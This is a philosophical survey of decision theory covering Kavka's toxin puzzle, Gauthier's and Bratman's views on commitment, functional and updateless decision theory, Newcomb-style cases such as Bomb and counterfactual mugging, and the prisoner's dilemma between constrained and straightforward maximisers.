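But the leader can't form the intention to retaliate just by wanting to. If he is both rational and good, he will treat the moral reasons against retaliating as decisive, and he can't intend to do what he thinks he would have decisive reason not to do. Pledging to retaliate would only be an attempt to form the intention. Someone vengeful could form it easily. Kavka concludes that a good leader might be morally right to try to corrupt himself, for instance through a re-education programme that taught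 him to care more about vengeance than about innocent lives. For similar reasons, a leader who is already vengeful might be wrong to reform.

The leader could instead hand the decision to a vengeful deputy or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka describes the leader's own altered future self as another agent of this kind. But the machine binds the leader, because it will retaliate whatever he wants by then. After re-education, he would still be free to hold back but would no longer want to.

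An obvious objection is that bluffing is more likely to succeed than self-corruption. Kavka replies that a leader can try to corrupt himself and bluff if that fails. When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of acquiring the real intention may be worth having. He accepts that real cases of this kind will be rare, because bluffing usually looks promising. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, agrees that only some cases of deterrence are paradoxical, since there is no good reason to form the intention when doing so is too risky or unlikely to succeed.

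The toxin puzzle shows that self-interested reasons can replace the moral ones. But the agent in that puzzle has to drink the toxin after the plan has succeeded, whereas a deterrer has to retaliate only after the plan has failed. Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100, and that a real intention to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. The intention would then reduce the expected harm from 10 units to 2, even counting the retaliation. A follower of an updateless theory who accepts these figures would choose the policy of retaliating if attacked. Once the attack has happened, however, CDT and EDT both recommend holding back, because retaliating can only add to the harm.

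### Gauthier on carrying out a plan that has paid

David Gauthier argues that it is rational to drink the toxin. He begins with an example adapted from Hume, in which one farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's and each would gain if they harvested both farms together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour will help only if he gets a sincere assurance that the help will be returned. To give one, the first farmer must intend to return the help and believe that he will. If he thinks that rational people always do what is best from that moment on, he can't give the assurance, and he harvests alone.

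Gauthier thinks this shows that the farmer has the wrong idea of rationality. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for people who use it, counting both the results of the acts it recommends and the benefits of what it makes possible, such as sincere assurances. When it is time to act, a person should compare how she expects her life to go if she keeps her commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made it. She should keep the commitment if doing so is at least as good. Otherwise, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she may do whatever is now best.

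A commitment can pass this test without being the best one available. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if it is worth that much to him. Likewise, Dora should drink. Even counting the illness, she is $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier adds that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to the couch for a million dollars. He thinks it must be more sensible to make up one's mind to drink, and sleep in one's own bed.

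This last argument is weaker than it looks. If somebody straps Dora down, she has no choice to make in the morning, so we can't infer what she should do without the straps from the fact that she was wise to accept them. A critic can accept that the disposition to drink is worth having and still think that drinking is a mistake. Gauthier replies that this treats rational action too much like true belief. A useful belief can be false because its truth depends on the facts. He thinks there is no such independent standard for acts, and that an act is rational if it comes from the way of deliberating that best serves the person's aims.

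Parfit (2001) tests that idea with a story about a man whose enemy tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The man's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the enemy threatens to kill them both unless the man gives him a coconut. The man had good reason to expect that his disposition would be best for him, so on an early version of Gauthier's view it is rational for him to refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but he later revised his view so that acting on a disposition is rational only if one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.

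The revision seems to spare the man with the coconut, but it still requires Dora to drink, since her disposition earned her a million dollars. It doesn't explain why that should matter in the afternoon, when she keeps the million whether she drinks or not. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that Gauthier fails to show that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

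Gauthier's test also gives a different verdict on threats. Suppose two neighbours share a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener with a ruined lane. Had he made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and because he can see this beforehand, he can't make the threat sincerely. Gauthier acknowledged that this conflicted with his own earlier defences of deterrence, and he went on in the same article to consider policies that cover more than one occasion. The test depends on how a commitment has turned out, whereas an updateless agent would consider the chances beforehand, when an intention to retaliate might still be expected to prevent an attack.

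### McClennen and Bratman on resolve

Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice. The usual alternative is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best plan that she expects to follow. An example in Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* brings out the difference. A man is going to a dinner party where he will drink a good deal of wine. While sober, he values the possible plans as follows:

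| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Drive there, take a cab home | −30 |
| Take a cab both ways | −40 |
| Drive both ways | −50 |

The sophisticated chooser foresees that after the wine he will think it safe to drive home. If he takes his car he will end up with −50, so he takes a cab both ways. Taking a cab there commits him, because it leaves him without a car at the end of the evening. A resolute chooser would drive there, take a cab home as planned, and end up 10 units better off, because he doesn't need to guard against changing his mind.

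Resolve is attractive in the dinner case because the man's judgement is better before dinner than after it. Dora's judgement won't be impaired tomorrow afternoon, when she will know everything she knew at midnight and also whether the money has arrived. If her resolve makes keeping to the plan matter to her for its own sake, as a defender of resolute choice might say, then she has a reason to drink and the puzzle has changed. Kavka specifies that his agent isn't someone who takes pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. If Dora's resolve doesn't change what she wants, she has to act against all her wishes at the time. McClennen can point out that resolute people end up richer, but by the afternoon she will already have the money.

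Bratman thinks that plans should have some stability, but that it isn't rational to drink the toxin. In a 1998 essay on the puzzle, he considers how a person would feel about her plan after it was over. Somebody who has resolved to stop at one glass of wine may be tempted to have another, but she will be glad the next day if she didn't, which supports keeping to the resolution. Dora would look back on a day of illness and wish that she hadn't drunk the toxin. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can't rationally form the intention to drink it.

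This explains why resisting temptation seems sensible and drinking the toxin doesn't, but it has a drawback in the case of the farmers. The first farmer would look back from Florida and wish he hadn't spent a day in his neighbour's fields, so on Bratman's view he can't give the assurance, and both farmers lose. Gauthier objects to any account of rationality that defeats the aims of those who follow it. A defender of Bratman can answer that people can only affect the future, and that if they want the benefits of a commitment, they may have to find something that binds them.

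### Spohn on deciding once

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues for taking one box and also tries to show that even a follower of CDT should drink the toxin. He calls his approach reflexive decision theory because an agent who uses it includes her own decisions among the causes and effects she considers.

In an ordinary causal diagram of the puzzle, the scanner's reading causes the reward and drinking causes illness. No arrow runs from drinking to the reading, so drinking only makes Dora ill. Spohn adds the decision to the diagram. If Dora decides only when she is standing in front of the vial, her decision comes too late to affect the scanner, and she should not drink. If she decides before midnight, that single decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Her choice is then between getting a million dollars with a day's illness and getting neither, so CDT recommends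 deciding to drink.

When Spohn removes the decision from the diagram again, he leaves an arrow from drinking back to the earlier reading. The arrow means that the two have a common cause, not that drinking changes the past. His view also differs from EDT because he rejects other correlations as reasons for acting. In a case like the smoking lesion problem, he would see no point in giving up cigarettes. But if the desire to smoke itself caused the cancer, he thinks a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke.

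The smoking comparison also suggests an objection. If the desire to smoke causes cancer and smoking doesn't, a person has good reason to avoid the desire. But if she has it anyway, refusing a cigarette won't protect her. Similarly, Dora has good reason to be in a state of having decided to drink, but by the next afternoon that state has already affected the scanner.

Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. He argues that, from their own point of view, agents can't expect to decide twice about the same act, because someone who expects to decide again later hasn't decided yet. He admits that it is less natural to assume an early decision in Newcomb's problem, but he sees no such weakness in the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire explicitly asks for one.

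He is right that if Dora expects to think again, she hasn't decided. But Kavka's terms leave her free to think again once the money has arrived, and under CDT she should then leave the vial alone. Either her decision at midnight can take away that freedom, in which case she can bind herself without a notary, or she has to find some reason to drink when she is standing in front of the vial.

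## Keeping a commitment after seeing the outcome: the hitchhiker, transparent boxes and the coin toss

Defenders of updateless theories think that Dora does have a reason to drink the toxin, because she would have bound herself to drink it. They usually argue for this with cases in which the agent has already seen the outcome by the time she has to act. She has no remaining doubt about a closed box or a scanner, and she knows exactly what she will lose by keeping to the policy.

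### A ride out of the desert

Dora is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will go to a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver cannot make Dora pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether somebody is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the case from Derek Parfit, count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

Once Dora is in the city, paying will only make her $1,000 poorer. She can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there. Ben does no better, although he would take one box from Nozick's predictor. In the city he already knows that the driver has rescued him, so he would learn nothing from paying except that he has lost $1,000.

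Both would welcome a contract that a court in the city would enforce. With a contract, the driver believes them 99% of the time, and their expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. Without one, it is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The contract is worth the difference, $979,010, to each of them. They have to sign before the driver decides, but she doesn't need to see the contract, because once they have signed it they can honestly tell her that they will pay.

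Anna signs and pays. Carl pays because he thinks, wrongly, that the driver could have him jailed. Emil pays because paying is part of the best policy for people stranded in deserts. The driver treats all three alike because each means it when they say they will pay.

### Two boxes in full view

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker faces the same choice as an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

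Without the last few words of that rule, the predictor would simply forecast whether the agent would take one box. An agent could then make every forecast about her wrong by deciding to take one box only when the million is missing. MacDermott and colleagues note that Meacham avoids this by not allowing agents to follow such policies. They prefer to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so that agents can follow any policy.

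With a 99% accurate predictor, the two main policies have these values in advance:

One box if the million is there, both if it isn't: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes whatever is there: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The difference is again $979,010, as with the hitchhiker, because each outcome here is worth $1,001,000 more than the corresponding outcome in the desert. Dora and Ben would both bind themselves to the first policy before the forecast if they could. If they have not done so and see that the box is full, they both take $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

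Many people nonetheless feel that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this comes from how the two problems are described. The abandoned $1,000 stands out in the boxes problem, while death in the desert stands out in the hitchhiker's, where failing to pay also betrays someone who has saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But the betrayal is more than a matter of description, because someone who would be ashamed to cheat her rescuer has a reason to pay that Dora, who cares only about her life and her money, doesn't have.

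Ben would pay to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. If he could wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecast what he would do while wearing it, he would take one box and probably get the million. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. The blindfold would not help Dora, who takes both boxes with or without it.

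### A lost toss

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks her for $100. If she wins, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 had she lost. She learns all this only when she learns that she has lost.

If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. Dora and Ben would both commit to paying before the toss, but after losing, they both keep their $100.

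A bond would have to be in place before the predictor makes its forecast and before the agent learns the result of the coin toss, though the coin may already have landed. If she already knows that she has lost, binding herself only costs her $100.

| | Value in advance of the costly policy | Value in advance of refusing | Price of keeping to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $1,000 |
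| Transparent boxes | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Coin toss, perfect predictor | $4,950 | $0 | $100 |

The coin toss is harder to accept than the other two cases. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she was going to pay, but someone who pays after losing the toss gets nothing in return, since she would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. A strong party asked to spare a weaker one may be in a similar position, because it already knows that it is the strong one.

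A commitment passes Gauthier's test if keeping it leaves a person at least as well off as if she had never made it. The hitchhiker's commitment passes easily. The loser of the coin toss would be $100 worse off than if she had never committed herself, so Gauthier would let her keep the money. Emil pays in both cases because he judges the policy by how it looked before the coin fell.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

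Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, posted on LessWrong in 2009, and FDT give almost the same instruction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace Dai's theory to two ideas. An agent should choose a whole policy rather than a single act, and she should assume that every instance of her decision procedure reaches the same result, including any that a predictor is running or reasoning about.

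They offer a simple argument for choosing policies. Someone who chooses a policy can always choose to react to each observation as Dora would, but Dora can't always imitate a policy-chooser, because after some observations she will want to do something else. So judged in advance, choosing a policy can't do worse than choosing as Dora does, and in these three cases it does better. They also point out that CDT also favors choosing policies if it is applied early enough. If Dora could send someone into the desert to act on her behalf, she would send Emil.

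When Emil sees the million, he asks what would follow if his way of deciding led him to take both boxes on seeing it. The predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the second box empty. He compares $990,010 with $11,000 and takes one box. He doesn't share Carl's belief in a trapdoor or think a signal travels back to the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares say he would be foolish to imagine acting differently without also imagining that a good forecast of his act was different.

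They give several arguments for following him. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the trouble of binding oneself. They add that the right theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems. They also ask whether a parent who believed CDT was correct would have to hide the textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she adopted it and did worse.

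Dora can accept most of this. She would like her daughter to be someone who pays drivers, and would like to be such a person herself the next time she crosses a desert. She denies only that this gives her a reason to go to the cash machine now. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess, accept that a rational person's recommendations for an act can change over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares put the most weight on results, and would endorse binding oneself if it made people better off.

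### Choosing a rule and setting aside what one sees

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to show how Dora's reasoning would have to change for her to act like Emil. In an ordinary causal graph of the transparent boxes, an arrow runs from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor has done, and arrows run from both the forecast and the act to the money. A mechanised graph adds, for each of these variables, another variable that determines how it is set. The one that determines the act is the agent's decision rule, and an arrow runs from it to the one that determines the forecast.

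Let D be the act, R the rule, O the observation and U the value of the outcome. The notation do(...) means setting a variable from outside, which changes only the things it causes. The theories then maximise the following expected values:

EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT's formula differs from CDT's in that it sets the agent's rule instead of her act and leaves out the observation. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to act as she would have bound herself to act.

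Suppose Dora compares rules instead of single acts but still takes into account that the second box is full. A rule of taking only the second box when it is full is then worth $1,000,000 to her, and a rule of taking both is worth $1,001,000, so she still takes both. If she also sets aside what she has seen, the values become $990,010 and $11,000, and she takes only the second box. If she sets aside what she has seen but compares single acts, she has to do the same thing whatever is in the boxes, and under CDT she again takes both.

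Emil ignores what he sees in the boxes only when he works out which policy is best. He still acts on what he sees, because his policy is to take the $1,000 if the second box is empty.

The graphs also show that an agent can drop the observation without adopting the rest of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues combine three ways of evaluating a choice with the two ways of treating observations to get six theories. They compare these theories on Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes, and a prisoner's dilemma in which two players with the same decision procedure choose separately. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

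| | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT that uses the observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The choices in the middle column depend only on how a theory treats observations. Updateless CDT takes only one transparent box, even though it uses an ordinary notion of cause. FDT uses a less ordinary notion, on which a player's decision settles what her twin does, but it chooses differently from updateless CDT only in the last column.

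Another difficulty is that an FDT agent needs to know how the world would look if a certain procedure gave a different result everywhere, and nobody knows of an experiment that would reveal this. By contrast, an EDT agent can learn what she needs by watching similar people choose. A CDT agent could run a randomised trial that assigns acts to people, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments, and an updateless CDT agent could run one that assigns rules. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that may not be well defined.

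### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill devised a case in which an agent loses far more than $1,000 by keeping to the best policy. She must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her, forecast that she would take the right-hand box, and so put the bomb in the left-hand one. If it had forecast that she would take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. A note explains all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict what she does again.

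CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. It is the better policy unless the agent values avoiding that death at more than $100 trillion trillion, and people accept much greater risks of dying whenever they cross a road to save a little money.

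MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that when an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. Emil already violates this principle in the transparent boxes case if he is certain of what he sees, but he loses only $1,000 there and still has a million.

Defenders of FDT answer that the agent is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and had extraordinarily bad luck. The bet looks foolish only because the story begins after it has gone wrong. This is a fair defence of the policy. But a gambler has to pay because someone will collect on her bet, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box.

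Another reply concerns what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, she would have taken it. The best policy is then to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left holds a bomb, and FDT's recommendation is the same as everybody else's. MacAskill's case therefore works only if the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb. But then she may wonder whether she is the simulation, and she can't be certain what her act will bring about, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't strictly apply. This doubt doesn't help Emil much. If Dora gives even odds to being the simulation, the left-hand box offers her an even chance of saving somebody $100 and an even chance of burning to death, so she would still pay the $100.

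*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies to such objections by arguing that taking one box must be the answer to Newcomb's problem, given the assumption that the agent and predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. In Bomb, though, MacAskill can grant that the forecast depended on the agent's procedure. He denies that this matters to someone who can see that taking the left-hand box would prove the forecast wrong and kill her.

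Someone who follows Gauthier's test avoids the bomb, since a person who burns to death is much worse off than if she had never made the commitment. She also gives up the $4,950 that the coin toss is worth in advance. Anyone who judges policies entirely by their prospects must accept some version of Bomb to get the $4,950, although they can adjust how bad the worst outcome has to be before the policy changes.

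### What would have happened otherwise?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he found Yudkowsky and Soares's paper unconvincing when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He calls some of its recommendations "insane". He thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face such a threat again, should obviously pay. She may wish she were the kind of person whom nobody blackmails, but that isn't one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

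Schwarz then questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Like Greene, he finds that the answer depends on the test. Among people who see a million dollars, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more, but followers of FDT see the million far more often. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count how often they see it, as an engineer trying to build a successful agent would. But the best design depends on the agent's environment, and the engineer may be able to get the same result without using FDT.

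One option is to change what the agent wants. A follower of CDT who hates breaking her word will pay the driver, and one who is proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours, where these situations are common and transparent boxes filled by predictors are rare. His agent still takes both boxes, but it will rarely lose money by doing so.

He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT in his place would stay childless and be happier.

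Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in fair problems, so they might call this one unfair because the father's choice matters too. But on their own view, father and son are following the same procedure, which is why FDT gives the advice it does. It would be more consistent to accept the advice and reply that if FDT had recommended otherwise, the son would probably not have existed to enjoy the happier life. Schwarz would answer that the son already exists, so his existence is no longer at stake.

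Part of the disagreement concerns counterfactual beliefs. Suppose the second box is empty. Schwarz says that, in ordinary English, Emil would get nothing if he took only that box. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as though Emil would get a million. If Emil believed that, he would be nearly as mistaken as Carl. Schwarz advises dropping the claim and saying only what would be true if FDT recommended taking one box. Emil can then agree with Dora about what each act would bring him, but disagree with her about whether that should determine his choice.

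This repair requires Emil to suppose something impossible. Mathematics fixes a procedure's result, so asking what would follow from a different result is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 didn't add up to 7,336. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false premise. If FDT recommended both boxes, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how somebody's forecast would have differed.

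Schwarz wonders why Emil doesn't simply suppose that he is the kind of person who takes one box, which is possible. This would also help with a problem MacAskill raises about when two things follow the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators are doing different sums. If its meaning is reversed there, they are doing the same sum and writing the answer differently. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machinery settles which description is right. A predictor's simulation might likewise count as Emil's procedure on one reading and not on another, and Emil's choice would depend on the reading.

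It is also unclear how closely the predictor must simulate the agent before FDT recommends taking one box. The predictor might forecast well just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that FDT would then treat the forecast as only a statistical pattern and recommend taking both. With predictors that understand the agent better and better, FDT's advice would have to switch at some point because of a tiny difference in how the predictor works. EDT and CDT have no such switch in Newcomb's problem, because EDT's advice depends only on the accuracy of the forecast and CDT's only on whether the act can influence it.

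### A theory of commitment rather than of choice

Some people sympathetic to FDT suggest that its critics and defenders are answering different questions. Dora may be right about what it is rational to choose in the city, they say, while FDT is about what she should commit herself to. Even Dora thinks it good to bind herself, before she sets out across the desert, to pay the driver. So, on this view, she should resolve today, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. If she succeeds, she will act as Emil does without having to believe that he is right about rationality or that anyone can influence the past.

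The proposal fits MacAskill's distinction between judging acts and judging characters, rules or procedures. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between these when they say that FDT achieves more, whereas the proposal judges commitments. It therefore gives up their claim that FDT is an account of what it is rational to do.

Dora may not be able to carry out the proposal. If she is still free to drop her resolution once she reaches the city, she has only an intention, and according to CDT she should then drop it. She can see this today, so she faces the same problem as in the toxin puzzle. Supporters of the proposal compare it to telling oneself at night to get up early, which works for some people. They imagine someone who takes her resolution so seriously that breaking it would feel like betraying her past self.

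Such a person has changed what she wants, as Schwarz recommended. If betraying her past self would feel worse than losing $1,000, she should pay the driver even under CDT. For the coin toss, it would only have to feel as bad as losing a little over $100. In Bomb, it would have to feel worse than burning to death. People can plausibly acquire the first two feelings, and most honest people probably have them already. Whether anyone could acquire the third is an open psychological question, and a sensible person might not want to.

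A resolution also comes too late to influence a predictor that has already gathered its information. Supporters reply that hardly anybody has been studying them closely enough for this to matter. That seems true of people, but it may not be true of a machine if someone has kept its original program.

### Can a resolution bind if nobody made it?

Suppose the driver makes one of her rare mistakes and believes Dora's lie in the desert. Dora is now standing next to the cash machine. She has never resolved to do anything about drivers. She would certainly have signed a contract in the desert if anyone had offered her one, but it is hard to see how that could bind her. Similarly, a householder whose house didn't burn down last year doesn't owe an insurance company the premium just because he would gladly have bought fire insurance if an agent had called.

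FDT's defenders can say that the comparison leaves out the predictor. An insurer that could predict what householders would do might cover all and only those who would pay the premium afterwards, without asking for a signature. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about the transparent boxes. Suppose an agent who has made no commitment sees the million, realises that she would have liked to commit herself to taking one box, and so takes just one. The predictor will probably have foreseen this reasoning, so an agent like her will usually find the million there.

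This shows that an agent can get the benefits of a commitment without having made one. But she gets the million because of how she will reason when she sees it, which was already true of her when the predictor made its forecast. The commitment she would have made only tells her which act to choose. Resolute choice at least requires an earlier plan to be loyal to, while Emil will follow a plan he first thinks of in front of the boxes. Dora doesn't reason like this, and telling her what she would have signed gives her no motive to start.

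Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the agent can make the resolution, but only after the predictor has its information. A researcher copies the original code of a program that has grown rich by trading shares. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he copies the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

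A program that follows CDT declines, because the researcher is reading the old code and nothing the program does now can change what he finds there. If he concludes that it will pay, he will release the virus, and a program that had made itself unable to pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewriting. An updateless version of CDT also gives in to the researcher, because it still treats what he reads in the old code as causally separate from what the program does.

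A program that followed FDT would assume that the researcher, reading its old code, will reach the same conclusion it does, so it would be willing to rewrite itself. But rewriting would add nothing, because the program would refuse to pay even if it never had the chance to rewrite itself, and the researcher could read that in the old code just as easily.

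## Two neighbours who can raid or refrain

In the earlier cases, the predictors and drivers only respond to what the agent is likely to do. Here, the neighbour must also decide whether to raid, and he could lose his own harvest.

Suppose Dora heads one of two equally strong villages. On the same night, each village either sends its men to raid the other's barn or keeps them at home, without knowing what the other has decided. Dora values the possible results as follows, and her neighbour values them in the same way from his side:

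| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| Dora refrains | 2/3 | 0 |
| Dora raids | 1 | 1/3 |

Raiding is the dominant action, because it brings Dora 1/3 more whatever the neighbour does. He can reason the same way. If both raid, each gets 1/3, although each would get 2/3 if both refrained. The villages are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual raiding is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

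Anna earned a million dollars by binding herself to take one box, but binding herself unconditionally to refrain from raiding would leave her with nothing. If she locked up her men's weapons and told the neighbour, he would get 2/3 by refraining and 1 by raiding, so he would raid. Committing to refrain helps her only if the commitment depends on whether he refrains too.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

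Each neighbour also faces a version of Newcomb's problem. The extra 1/3 from raiding corresponds to the $1,000, and the 2/3 from the other's restraint corresponds to the million. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars he can see, and he receives a million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his thousand.

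Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma by removing details that don't matter. The agent must be unable to influence the prediction, but the predictor could make it during or after the choice instead of before. Nobody has to predict anything, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make a prediction. One such process is putting a replica of the agent in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the easiest one to find is another person with the same choice to make.

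Lewis measures how good a replica the other person must be by averaging the probability that the two will act alike if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that they will act alike if she leaves it. EDT recommends leaving it when the average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. For the villages r is 1/2, so the threshold is 3/4. If Ben, who follows EDT, thinks there is an 80% chance that his neighbour will do whatever he does, he expects about 0.53 from refraining and 0.47 from raiding. Lewis would raid no matter how alike the neighbours were, for the same reason he would take both boxes, and Dora agrees.

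The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that two people can be almost certain to act alike even when neither's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose Ben is nearly sure that he will refrain, because he has never raided anybody, and nearly sure that his neighbour will refrain, because a flood has closed the road. If Ben raided, he would have no reason to expect a raid in return. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that such cases exist but replies that Lewis meant people who reason alike, not people who merely act alike. Lewis's average still gives the right answer here. The probability that the neighbour refrains if Ben refrains is close to 1, and the probability that the neighbour raids if Ben raids is close to 0, so the average is about a half and EDT recommends raiding.

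José Luis Bermúdez objects more radically that neighbours who know they are good replicas of each other are no longer in a real prisoner's dilemma, since neither can take seriously the outcomes in which only one of them raids. Badici answers that Lewis never required so much confidence. If Ben is 80% confident that both villages will choose alike, he still thinks there is one chance in five that only one will raid.

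### Being someone who refrains

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that rational people can escape the dilemma by having the right disposition. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser refrains if she expects her neighbour to refrain and both will then do better than if they raided each other. Otherwise she raids. Let Fay be a constrained maximiser.

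Gauthier begins with transparent people, who can see one another's dispositions. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two opposing arguments in Gauthier. The first favours being straightforward, because a straightforward maximiser gets 1 and Fay gets 2/3 if the neighbour is going to refrain, and each gets 1/3 if he is going to raid. Gauthier rejects this argument because what the neighbour does depends on the disposition he sees. A constrained neighbour will refrain when he meets Fay and raid when he meets a straightforward maximiser, so Fay gets 2/3 and the straightforward maximiser gets 1/3. Dora can agree with Gauthier so far. If she could choose her disposition before the neighbour looked at it, her choice would affect what he did, as signing the notary's contract on Monday affected the forecast.

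Real people are only translucent, in Gauthier's word. Others can often tell what they are like, but they make mistakes. To see whether Fay's disposition still pays, let

- s be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers,
- p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and so both refrain,
- q be the probability that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one who has seen what she is like, and who therefore raids her while she refrains.

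In all other meetings both sides raid and get 1/3. Compared with that, Fay gains 1/3 whenever she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and loses 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone like Fay. If people meet at random, their expected results are:

Constrained: 1/3 + sp/3 − (1 − s)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2sq/3

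Fay does better when sp − (1 − s)q is greater than 2sq, which simplifies to:

p/q > 1 + 1/s

If half the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 3. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time and straightforward ones exploit them 15% of the time, the ratio is 4, and Fay can expect about 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a straightforward maximiser. If exploitation rises to 25%, the ratio falls to 2.4, and she would do better to be straightforward. When only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, so the disposition is hardest to justify for the first people to adopt it.

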